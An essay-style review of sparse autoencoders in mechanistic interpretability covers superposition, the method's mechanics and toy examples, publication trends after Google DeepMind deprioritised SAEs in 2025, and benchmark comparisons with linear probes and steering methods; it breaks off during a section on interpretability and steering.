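# The rise and partial retreat of sparse autoencoders as evidence of how long alignment frameworks last

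## Sparse autoencoders and the claim that alignment frameworks last a few years

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to try to split that activity into parts a person can name. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks. Many researchers in the field hope their results will help with AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. SAEs became the field's leading method in 2023 and 2024. In March 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind announced that they were giving SAEs lower priority, and enthusiasm cooled elsewhere too.

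The episode can serve as evidence about how long research frameworks in alignment last, a framework being a shared set of assumptions, methods and standards that organises a group's research. The argument goes like this:

1. SAEs became a leading framework in mechanistic interpretability.
2. They lost that place within about two years.
3. Earlier frameworks in the field fared similarly.
4. So the frameworks that lead now will probably lose their places soon too.

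There is good evidence that SAEs once led. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* described variations on them as the predominant way of extracting features from a model, and Goodfire, an interpretability company, counted them among the most popular methods even while proposing a rival. It is less clear that they have lost that position. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* treats the talk that SAEs don't work as an overcorrection, and Anthropic, the AI company behind much of the early work, used one in 2026 to examine its model Claude Mythos Preview. The claim also generalizes from interpretability to all of alignment research, which includes training methods, human oversight and a good deal of theory, and frameworks in those areas may last for longer or shorter times.

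Several published pieces come close to making the whole argument. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) reviews methods and findings from the feature visualisations of 2015 to SAEs, and argues that each caused brief excitement but none lasted. It concludes that funders should scale the field down. Sharkey's *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025) divides the field's history into a first wave from about 2012 to 2021 and a second from 2022, with a crisis in the second beginning around 2025. *The Story So Far*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a breakthrough in 2023, confusion by 2024 or 2025, and then researchers giving up on finding one true technique.

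None of these authors gives a rate at which alignment frameworks fall out of favor, so no such rate should be attributed to them. By Sharkey's dates, the first wave lasted roughly nine years, which fits badly with "every few years", but Sharkey does not use those dates to make a forecast. Anyone who derives a number from these histories needs to argue for it separately.

### Activations, neurons and superposition

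A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activation, which the next layer takes as input. A layer of 512 neurons produces one number per neuron, and the list can be pictured as an arrow in a space with 512 axes.

Researchers have far better access to the neurons in a neural network than neuroscientists have to those in a brain. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* explains that they can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input. The obvious plan was therefore to work out what each neuron responds to and build up from there. This is difficult because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in an image classifier that responds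 to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving the features overlapping directions in activation space. A feature here is a property of the input that the model is thought to represent, such as "this text is in Korean". Under the hypothesis, each feature has its own direction, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by the feature's strength. A single neuron then responds slightly to many features and looks polysemantic.

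A space of n dimensions holds only n directions at right angles to one another. But Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the number of directions *almost* at right angles can grow exponentially with n. This leaves room for a model to represent more features than it has dimensions, though the features interfere with one another. When one is active, its neighbours look slightly active as well. If features are sparse, so that each is absent from most inputs, two neighbours are rarely active together and the interference does little harm.

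Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in very small networks. They gave a network five features of varying importance but only two dimensions to store them in. The network had to compress the features into those dimensions and then reconstruct them, with a ReLU (a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone) as the last step. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Without the ReLU, storing more features than it has dimensions never reduces such a network's error.

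These were synthetic features in tiny networks, and Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks. They also struggled to define a feature. They considered "any function of the input" and "any property a human can understand", then settled for a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admitted that this definition was slightly circular.

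Polysemantic neurons, which researchers observe, are also easy to confuse with superposition, which is a theory about them. Bricken and colleagues give an example of polysemanticity without superposition. Take a model with a single neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common situations, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model predicts perfectly there and splits its prediction evenly among three words otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires in two of the four, the model always splits its prediction between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though the model has no superposition. Some later studies of neurons dispute the superposition hypothesis more directly. For the rise of SAEs, though, it mattered more that many researchers took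 the hypothesis as their working assumption.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If activations are sums of a few feature directions drawn from a long list, then the job is to recover the list. Mathematicians had studied this problem for decades as sparse dictionary learning. An SAE is a cheap way of attacking it. It has an encoder, which turns an activation x into a longer list f, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild x from f. In the notation of Bricken and colleagues:

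f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of f), averaged over the training data

W_e and W_d are tables of weights, b_e and b_d are constant offsets, and training determines all four. Each entry of f, together with the matching column of W_d, is called a latent. The entry gives the latent's strength on this input, and the column gives its direction in activation space. A latent is a candidate for a feature, but it may not be one.

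The encoder subtracts b_d, takes the dot product of the remainder with each encoder direction, adds b_e, and sets negative values to zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction by its strength, sums the results, and adds b_d back. The first term of the loss penalises reconstruction error. The second, whose weight λ the researcher chooses, penalises total latent activity and so favours explanations that use few latents. The columns of W_d must have length one, because otherwise the SAE could reduce this penalty by shrinking every latent and lengthening its direction to match.

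Training an SAE requires no labels. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on about eight billion activations from a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. Their dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 latents, and they looked most closely at one with 4,096. After training, they worked out what each latent meant from the text on which it was active and from its effect on the model's output.

A small example, worked by hand, shows what a sparse autoencoder can and cannot recover. It has three directions of length one in a plane, 120 degrees apart, which Elhage and colleagues found to be the best arrangement for three equally important, equally sparse features in two dimensions. The encoder and decoder both use these directions, and the offsets are zero. Any two of the directions have a dot product of −½, so a feature on one of them registers as minus half its strength on each of the others.

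If the activation is 2 along the first direction, the encoder computes 2, −1 and −1. The ReLU removes all of the interference by setting the two negative values to zero, which leaves latents of (2, 0, 0). The decoder then returns twice the first direction, which is exactly the original activation.

Now suppose the first two features are both present with strength 1, so the activation is the sum of their directions. The first latent receives 1 from its own feature and −½ from the second, for a total of ½. The second latent also totals ½. The third receives −1, which becomes zero. The latents are (½, ½, 0), and the decoder returns an activation that has the right direction but half the size. If all three features are present with strength 1, their directions cancel and the activation is zero, the same as when no features are present, so no decoder could recover the features from it.

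The SAE's accuracy therefore depends on how often features occur together. If each of the three appears independently on 1% of inputs, about 99% of the inputs with any of them have exactly one, and the SAE gets those right. If each appeared on half of all inputs, 57% of the inputs with any of them would have two or three, and the SAE would get all of those wrong.

Because the three directions sum to zero, adding the same amount to every latent leaves the rebuilt activation unchanged. Latents of (2, 0, 0), (3, 1, 1) and (12, 10, 10) all give the same perfect copy, so they differ only in their penalties, which are 2λ, 5λ and 32λ. The penalty, the second term of the loss, is essential because any dictionary with more directions than dimensions allows different latents to produce the same activation.

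However, the sparsity penalty also makes latents too small. If one latent with value f has to reconstruct an activation of 2, the loss is (2 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 2 − λ/2, slightly below the correct value. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) discusses this shrinkage and the redesigns meant to reduce it. One of these, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty, keeps the K largest latents and sets the rest to zero.

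Unlike the toy case, real SAEs use different directions for encoding and decoding. Bricken and colleagues found that when two latents had similar decoder directions, training tilted their encoder directions further apart, which reduced the crosstalk. In the plane, however, no choice of encoder weights and offsets activates the right latents for all three single features and all three pairs. For example, if the first latent's encoder direction is at right angles to the second feature, that latent responds correctly when the first two features occur together but doesn't activate when the first and third do.

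A slower method could do better on the pairs by searching for the smallest set of non-negative latents that rebuilds the activation exactly. For the first two features together, it would find (1, 1, 0). Bricken and colleagues tried several classic dictionary-learning methods but preferred the SAE, because it could handle very large datasets and they worried that a stronger method might find features that the model itself cannot access. That worry seems reasonable, but choosing the SAE meant accepting an approximation from the start, so a failure of SAEs need not be a failure of the theory behind them.

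### What researchers hoped to do with the features

Bricken and colleagues meant the dictionary only as a starting point. To be useful, it had to meet three conditions: people could say when each feature is active; they could say what it does to later layers, and the two accounts would agree; and the features together would account for a significant part of what the layer does. With such a dictionary, they expected to be able to monitor a model for a particular feature, change the model's behaviour predictably by turning features up or down (now usually called steering), check whether the model had used a given property of the input to produce an answer, and design inputs that activate a chosen feature.

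Elhage and colleagues' larger ambition was to make models safer by finding grounds for confidence that a model would never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. Testing its behaviour cannot provide this, because nobody can test every input. A complete list of the model's features might, since researchers could then make claims about all of them, including any they had not thought to look for. Elhage and colleagues had in mind claims such as "no deception feature takes part in certain circuits", where a circuit is a group of connected features that carry out a computation together. They saw that they should not aim to show that a model has no deception feature at all, because a model that understands the world has to represent deception somehow.

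The larger hope requires a dictionary that is complete or close to it, whereas a single good latent is enough to detect one kind of harmful request. An SAE could therefore be useful for detecting those requests even if its dictionary is far too incomplete for the larger hope. Researchers could also learn a lot about a model from an SAE that is worse than a simpler method at detecting harmful requests. The claim that SAEs failed is therefore unclear unless it specifies which use is meant.

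Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that they had no satisfactory measure of whether an SAE had found good features, and that they were to some extent "wandering in the dark". They took no position on whether models are really made of features or whether features are just a convenient description. They estimated that an SAE with 100 latents per neuron, on a layer of 10,000 neurons, would have about 20 billion parameters, and that training it might cost more than training the model under study. Still, they were encouraged that much of the remaining work now looked like engineering at scale, which the large AI companies know how to do. That probably made the programme easier to back than one that still needed a new idea.

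### Three sizes of framework

The conclusion about turnover depends on how broadly "framework" is defined. In the narrowest sense, a framework is a single tool or method, such as the SAE. Swapping the SAE's penalty for a TopK rule modifies the tool but does not replace it.

Sharkey uses "wave", or "mini-paradigm", to mean a method together with the theory that motivates it. In this case, the method is SAEs and their close relatives, and the theory is the superposition hypothesis plus the idea that features are the basic units of a network. A paradigm is the outlook of a whole field, including its standards for what counts as a contribution. Sharkey thinks mechanistic interpretability inherited its paradigm from computational neuroscience and connectionism (the older study of mind through networks of simple units). In that paradigm, networks represent things and researchers try to find the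 representations. He grants that this choice of paradigm is subjective, and that someone who sees the field as a branch of machine learning could fairly say it has no paradigm yet.

A turnover happens when one framework replaces another as the leading one, and the turnover rate is the number of turnovers per year. Many people can keep using a framework after it loses its lead, so continued use of SAEs does not rule out a turnover. A framework can also be in crisis before anything is ready to replace it. Sharkey thought this was true of the second wave in 2025. He proposed a possible successor that splits up a network's weights instead of its activations, but said explicitly that this did not yet amount to a third wave. On his account, the retreat from SAEs set back a tool and was a crisis for a wave, but the paradigm remained in place. A count of turnovers that mixes tools, waves and paradigms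 will be too high, because tools come and go within waves, and waves within paradigms.

The catch-all hypothesis is that none of the explanations proposed so far is correct. If leading alignment frameworks really do last only a few years, that is some reason to give the catch-all a higher probability, though how much higher depends on how large the short-lived frameworks are.

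## How fast the method spread, from the publication record

### From toy networks to GPT-4

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), traces a precedent for the method to 2018, when Trifonov and colleagues published sparse, interpretable representations of sentences. The work that made SAEs popular began with *Toy Models of Superposition*, which Elhage and colleagues published on 14 September 2022. The paper contained no SAE or language model, but to their knowledge it was the first unambiguous demonstration of superposition in a neural network.

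Sharkey, Braun and Millidge followed on 13 December 2022 with an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They invented a set of features, mixed them into synthetic activations, and showed that an SAE of a suitable size could recover them. They also tried SAEs on a small language model, with preliminary results.

Results on language models came in autumn 2023. In September, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, which studied two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, using dictionaries a few times wider than the activations. They reported that the latents scored higher on an automated test of interpretability than directions from older methods such as principal component analysis. Bricken and colleagues' *Towards Monosemanticity* followed on 5 October and used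 a one-layer model with dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind posted an open-source replication less than three weeks later, on 23 October, according to *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, a forum's index of posts on the topic. Neuronpedia, a platform for SAE research, launched in March 2024, according to the same index.

The three large AI companies then applied the method to much bigger models within about four months:

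- In April 2024, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced Gated SAEs, which reduce shrinkage by deciding whether a latent is active separately from how strong it is. On models of up to seven billion parameters, they reported reconstructions about as good as a standard SAE's with half as many active latents.
- In May, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They claimed that many latents stood for abstract concepts, that some responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, and that turning latents up changed the model's behaviour in the expected way. Their best-known demonstration was a version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge.
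- In June, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, using the TopK rule. Their main claim was that reconstruction improved predictably as they increased the size of the dictionary and the computing power.
- At the end of July, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models, with over 30 million latents between them. It covered every layer of the two smaller models. The claim here was a practical one, that researchers without the means to train SAEs at this scale could now study them.

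Anthropic's largest dictionary grew more than 250-fold in under eight months. This was the "engineering at scale" that Bricken and colleagues had hoped for.

How long the framework seems to have lasted also depends on the starting date. Google DeepMind's March 2025 announcement came 27 months after the interim report, almost 18 months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, and eight months after Gemma Scope. The second figure is probably the best measure of how long the framework led, since SAEs had few users before October 2023.

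### Did output fall after March 2025?

SAE papers are hard to count with a keyword search because the phrase "sparse autoencoder" is older than this use of it. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), for example, cites a study that used a stacked sparse autoencoder to classify cancers. The counts below avoid this problem by either measuring something broader or checking each paper.

*A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a forum post that traces the field through 323 documented events, counts papers on arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review. Its search covers mechanistic interpretability, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and probing together. Lamsiyah and colleagues count only SAE studies, mostly on language. They searched Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar and the ACL Anthology up to 12 October 2026 for topics including sparse autoencoders, dictionary learning, feature circuits and activation steering,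 and kept 138 of 194 candidates. In *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*, Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026) report the number of submissions to the workshop, whose programme they chaired. It met at the machine-learning conferences ICML in 2024, NeurIPS in 2025 and ICML in 2026.

| Year | arXiv papers on interpretability and probing (*A Genealogy of AI Safety*) | SAE studies, by year of publication (Lamsiyah and colleagues) | Workshop submissions, all methods (Arditi and colleagues) |
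|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 69 | – | – |
| 2022 | 81 | – | – |
| 2023 | 125 | 1 | – |
| 2024 | 257 | 18 | 143 |
| 2025 | 657 | 53 | 320 |
| 2026 | – | 66 (to 12 October) | 801 |

None of these series falls after March 2025. Some growth is to be expected, since arXiv's whole computer science section grew by about 25% a year from 2023 to 2025, according to an estimate in *KnowMe Paper Radar* (2026). At that rate, interpretability papers would have risen from 257 in 2024 to about 320 in 2025, less than half the actual number. Interpretability also outgrew AI safety as a whole, which rose from 2,191 papers in 2024 to 3,813 in 2025, according to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*. But annual totals don't show how much of the growth came before March, and the search does not separate SAEs from probing, which includes the simpler methods that compete with them.

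The workshop figures are no better at isolating SAE papers, but they are better on timing, because submissions to both later editions came after March 2025. Submissions rose so steeply between those editions that the number of SAE papers could have fallen only if their share had dropped by more than 60%. That is possible, but it would be a very fast decline for seven months. It seems more likely that SAEs lost some of their share while the number of papers on them kept rising.

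Some of the new submissions were probably not serious research. Arditi and colleagues ran every paper through a detector of AI-written text and found that such writing was becoming more common. Single-author papers, which tended to score higher on the detector, rose from 9% of submissions in 2024 to 24% in 2026. They don't explain most of the growth, because submissions with more than one author still rose from about 130 to about 600. AI tools may well have made those papers easier to produce too, and Arditi and colleagues do not try to separate that effect from growing interest in the field.

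The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues is the only one of the three to count SAE studies separately, and it gives a more mixed picture. Its total rises from 53 studies in 2025 to 66 in 2026, but speech and multimodal work (which combines text with images or sound) accounts for ten of the 13 extra studies. Studies in all other areas rose from 52 to 55. Those mainly about dictionary design fell from 12 to ten, while those mainly about safety and alignment rose from six to nine. The numbers are small, the survey is selective, the 2026 data are incomplete, and Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against reading the counts as a growth curve. The counts are about as consistent with a plateau in the areas where the method was first used as with slow growth there.

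The claim that SAEs lost their lead depends more on their share of interpretability research than on their total number of papers. *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, part of a 2025 review of technical AI safety, sorts papers into 14 categories. The sparse coding category, which includes SAEs, has 44 papers, more than any other. That is 22% of the 202 papers listed, if none appears twice. Activation engineering, which covers steering, has 15, and monitoring for particular concepts has 11. By number of papers, SAEs still led in the year when they are supposed to have lost their lead. *Sparse Coding*, the review's page on the category, estimates that the equivalent of 50 to 100 people were working on it full-time.

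The trend in these counts is more trustworthy than their size, which means little on its own. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports a search of one scholarly database that found three publications on "mechanistic interpretability" in 2022, nine in 2023 and 23 in 2024. The 2024 count is less than a tenth of the number in the arXiv series for that year, but both series show steep growth.

### Vision, biology and social science

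Researchers applied SAEs outside language models both before and after March 2025. The forum's index lists a project from October 2024 that used them to generate radiology reports. InterPLM, cited in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, applied them to protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of text. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites a study of whether researchers could use SAEs to interpret models of gene expression.

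*Why SAEs Suddenly Everywhere* (2026), an anonymous blog post, reports at least ten SAE papers at NeurIPS 2025 and five more at ICLR 2026. It gives no counting method, and the true figures could be much higher. The post mentions NeurIPS work on an image generator and on a model that reads pathology slides, in which latents tracked the numbers of different types of cell. Researchers were still redesigning the tool as well as using it. At CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proposed an SAE that sets its own level of sparsity in *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*.

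In social science, HypotheSAEs, a method presented at ICML in 2025, uses latents to suggest hypotheses. A language model describes each latent in words, such as "mentions being surprised or shocked", and researchers test whether that property predicts an outcome. On real data, including US congressional speeches and online headlines, the method produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as the baselines.

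*Learning Retrieval Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Formal et al., 2026) also applied SAEs to search, representing documents by SAE latents instead of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its models beat vocabulary-based ones on searches in several languages and on subjects outside the training data.

These are real successes, but they require less of an SAE than mechanistic interpretability does. A search engine works if it finds the right documents, and a hypothesis about headlines is good if it predicts which ones people click. Neither depends on the latents being the units in which the original model computes. Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise distinguish a feature's usefulness for a task from evidence that the model relies on it.

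Some users of the method reject part of the original account. Girrbach and Akata (2026) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* that latents are themes running through a collection of data rather than directions for steering a model. Any count of SAE research would include their paper, but it would be odd to treat it as support for the programme that Bricken and colleagues set out.

A method can also disappear from discussions of alignment because it has succeeded elsewhere. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* describes this happening to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. Papers on it and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, as it stopped being a safety topic and became a standard part of building language models. If the same is happening to SAEs, the number of papers could keep rising long after alignment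 researchers have moved on. The rise in safety and alignment studies from six to nine is weak evidence that this has not happened yet.

### Delay, cheap entry and critical papers

Papers often appear well after their authors choose a method. *ClasSAE* (2026) cites OpenAI's work on GPT-4 as a June 2024 preprint, while *Beyond SAEs* (2026) cites it as a 2025 conference paper. Lamsiyah and colleagues use the later date in such cases, so their figure for 2025 includes research that was finished before Google DeepMind's announcement. The delay can be longer. They date a study by Heap and colleagues to 2026, although it was public as a preprint in January 2025.

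That study also criticizes how researchers evaluate SAEs, but a count of papers gives it the same weight as an enthusiastic paper. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* examines whether SAEs beat random baselines, and *Beyond SAEs* proposes an alternative. Increasing criticism can therefore look like growing adoption. The counts do measure attention, since people rarely write papers about a method they consider irrelevant.

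The number of papers also reflects how easy the method has become to use. After Gemma Scope, a newcomer could write an SAE paper without training an SAE, and many authors seem to have done so. In the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues, 64 studies used or compared existing dictionaries to describe what a model represents, while only eight with that aim changed how a dictionary allocates its active latents. The finished dictionaries remain available whatever their makers now think of the approach, so papers that use them may keep appearing even if the large companies train no more.

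New work was still appearing in autumn 2026. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) used an SAE to study how a model changes when it trains on its own output, and *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) examined diagrams that trace how latents influence one another. Either project could have started after March 2025, but most conference papers published in 2025 must have started earlier. If the announcement discouraged new SAE projects, the effect on conference papers would appear mainly in the 2026 and 2027 totals.

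## Experiments comparing sparse autoencoders with simpler methods

Publication counts don't measure whether SAEs work better than the alternatives. Researchers have no list of a language model's true features to check an SAE's features against, so they mostly judged SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of active latents. An SAE can do well on that measure without helping anyone understand or control a model.

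In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) argued for a harder test, in which researchers compare the SAE with a strong, simpler method (the baseline) on a downstream task. A downstream task is one that researchers can state without mentioning interpretability. At the time, the team knew of only three studies in which SAEs had helped with such a task and two in which they had not.

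When Google DeepMind's researchers gave SAEs lower priority, they weighed comparisons that appeared between October 2024 and March 2025. These covered detection, steering and the removal of knowledge from a model.

### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported using the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to try to detect harmful user requests. To make the task harder, they disguised some harmful requests with wording meant to get past a model's safeguards. They also turned some into harmless requests that still looked harmful, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. They trained on 4,046 prompts, checked the results on 1,014 similar ones, and then tested on 3,850 from other sources with other disguises.

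The baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activations. It multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. Smith and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1.

The researchers expected the linear probe to do better on familiar prompts but thought SAEs might do better on unfamiliar ones. A linear probe can use any direction in the activation, including directions that reflect quirks of the training set. If SAE latents represent meaningful concepts, a probe restricted to a few of them should be less likely to rely on those quirks.

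The linear probe instead did better on unfamiliar prompts, scoring 0.999 on them and 1.0 on the training and validation prompts. No single latent could fit the training set. A probe using about 20 latents fit it and did well on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones.

Smith and colleagues suspected that the SAEs were at a disadvantage because their training data had not included the model's side of conversations. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap, and training new SAEs entirely on chat data gave similar results.

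Another test helps explain the gap. Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of on the original activations. This lowered the AUROC by no more than about 0.002 on familiar prompts, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar prompts with the original SAE and 0.039 with a fine-tuned one. On these unfamiliar prompts, the probe using the original SAE ranked about one harmful–harmless pair in 20 the wrong way round, instead of about one in 1,000. The SAE was discarding information that the probe needed for unfamiliar prompts.

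The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs because they had helped clean the data used to train the linear probe. Early on, Smith and colleagues found that one of the SAE latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and similar clues before training the final probes. If they hadn't, the linear probe would presumably have learned the clues too and generalised worse. They thought they could probably have found the problem without SAEs, given more time.

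### 113 datasets under difficult conditions

Because a single task might suit SAEs badly, Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

The experiment modeled a practitioner who tries several methods, picks the one that does best on validation data, and uses it on new data. The practitioner starts with five baselines: logistic regression (a standard linear probe) and four alternatives, including a small neural network. If SAE probes are useful, adding them to these baselines should improve the average result on new data.

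With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues did not find this surprising, since plenty of good data leaves little for an SAE to add. They then made the conditions harder in four ways:

- **Scarce data.** They cut the training set to as few as two examples. Adding SAE probes brought no average improvement at any size.
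- **Class imbalance.** They varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, again with no average improvement.
- **Label noise.** They flipped up to half of the training labels. Because this also corrupts the validation data, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and it did no better on average.
- **Distribution shift.** On eight tasks, they changed the test data, for example by translating it or altering the names. Logistic regression generally held up better than the SAE probe.

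One of the shifted tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent did this with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 when the text was translated into French. It responded most strongly to the English phrase and not at all to the French one. Its automatic description, "mentions of living rooms", did not reflect this limitation. Templeton and colleagues had reported latents that responded to the same concept in several languages, but evidently not every latent with a plausible label does so.

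The study's results also depended heavily on the choice of baseline. Anthropic researchers had reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly beat ordinary ones at detecting biology-related misuse. Their SAE probe used each latent's strongest activation anywhere in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the activations at the end. With only those activations, the SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the SAE probes use the whole prompt, on a sample of 60 datasets, the figure rose to 19.6%, but the baselines still used only the end. Once they added a baseline that learned which parts of the prompt to use, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

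Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Better SAEs might still improve the results, and they called their study one data point, not a "wholesale critique" of SAEs. It is a substantial one, though, because it covers many tasks and includes conditions they chose in the hope of favouring SAEs.

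### Steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on two separate problems, detecting a concept and making a model express it, using 500 concepts and two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The concepts came from a public list of labels that a language model had written for the Gemma Scope latents. Each concept therefore had a latent that supposedly represented it, which should have helped the SAEs.

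The steering test measured whether each method could make the model include a concept while answering an unrelated instruction. A language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of these grades, which is zero if any grade is zero.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), a later study, gives two examples of how this works. When asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, a model with a "China" latent turned up recommended the Forbidden City. The answer got full marks for the concept but zero for the instruction, so its overall score was zero. With an "alcohol" latent turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly. That answer received grades of 2, 2 and 1, for an overall score of 1.5.

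Wu and colleagues reported averages for methods including difference in means, LoRA and ReFT-r1. Difference in means is very simple: it subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little compute. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both detection and steering.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
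|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its public label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

SAEs did badly at detection when Wu and colleagues chose latents by their public labels. When they instead chose the latent that best separated the labelled training examples, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, closing about 90% of the gap to difference in means. So the public labels were a bigger problem than the dictionary. But 0.917 is not very impressive, because a classifier that only counted words did about as well without looking inside the model.

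Choosing better detectors did not improve steering. SAEs remained far behind prompting and fine-tuning, although they beat the linear probe, which was one of the best detectors. The direction that best detects a concept is evidently not always a good direction for producing it. With the larger model, prompting's score rose from about 0.7 to nearly 1.1, while SAE steering stayed about the same.

Wu and colleagues acknowledged that poor labels were at least partly to blame for the SAEs' results. In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen followed this up using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions by topic. They looked for latents whose activity matched particular tags. They kept tags with at least 50 posts, removed latents that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, and took the 50 best matches. Steering Gemma 2 9B with these latents worked far better than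 the SAE steering Wu and colleagues had reported. On several forums, it scored about as well as Wu and colleagues' LoRA result, but below prompting.

This is good evidence that the original result understated what some latents can do, but weaker evidence that SAEs match LoRA. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from the earlier study instead of running LoRA on their own concepts. Those concepts may have been easier, since prompting also scored higher on them than on the original ones. The method didn't work well on Llama 3.1 8B. It also needs labelled data, which removes some of the appeal of a tool that trains without labels.

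Wu and colleagues describe choosing a separate steering strength for each concept in AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen do the same for each latent, though they present this as a departure from AxBench. The clearer difference is that they tested each strength on 20 instructions instead of ten, which would make the choice more reliable.

SAE steering has beaten prompting on at least one narrow task. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Morise (2026) tried to make models ask particular kinds of question about a topic, such as its causes, the evidence or the alternatives. On Gemma 2 9B, steering vectors built from many latents beat prompting for five of the seven kinds. However, Morise built the vectors from thousands of labelled examples and reported the best result across a range of steering strengths. Tests on 500 varied concepts are a better guide to how often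 SAE steering beats prompting.

### Interpretability and steering success

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs with more interpretable latents are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs, covering three language models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe a latent from examples and then predict which new passages would activate it. They measured steering with the AxBench procedure.

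Kendall's tau measures how well the rankings of SAEs by interpretability and by steering agree. It is the number of pairs in which the more interpretable SAE also steers better, minus the number in which it steers worse, divided by the total number of pairs. The version used here also corrects for ties. Tau was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.159 to 0.419. Ignoring ties, this means that the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% if there were no relationship.

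The relationship was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, with a tau of 0.543 when about 50 latents were active at a time. With about 520 active, tau was −0.219, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

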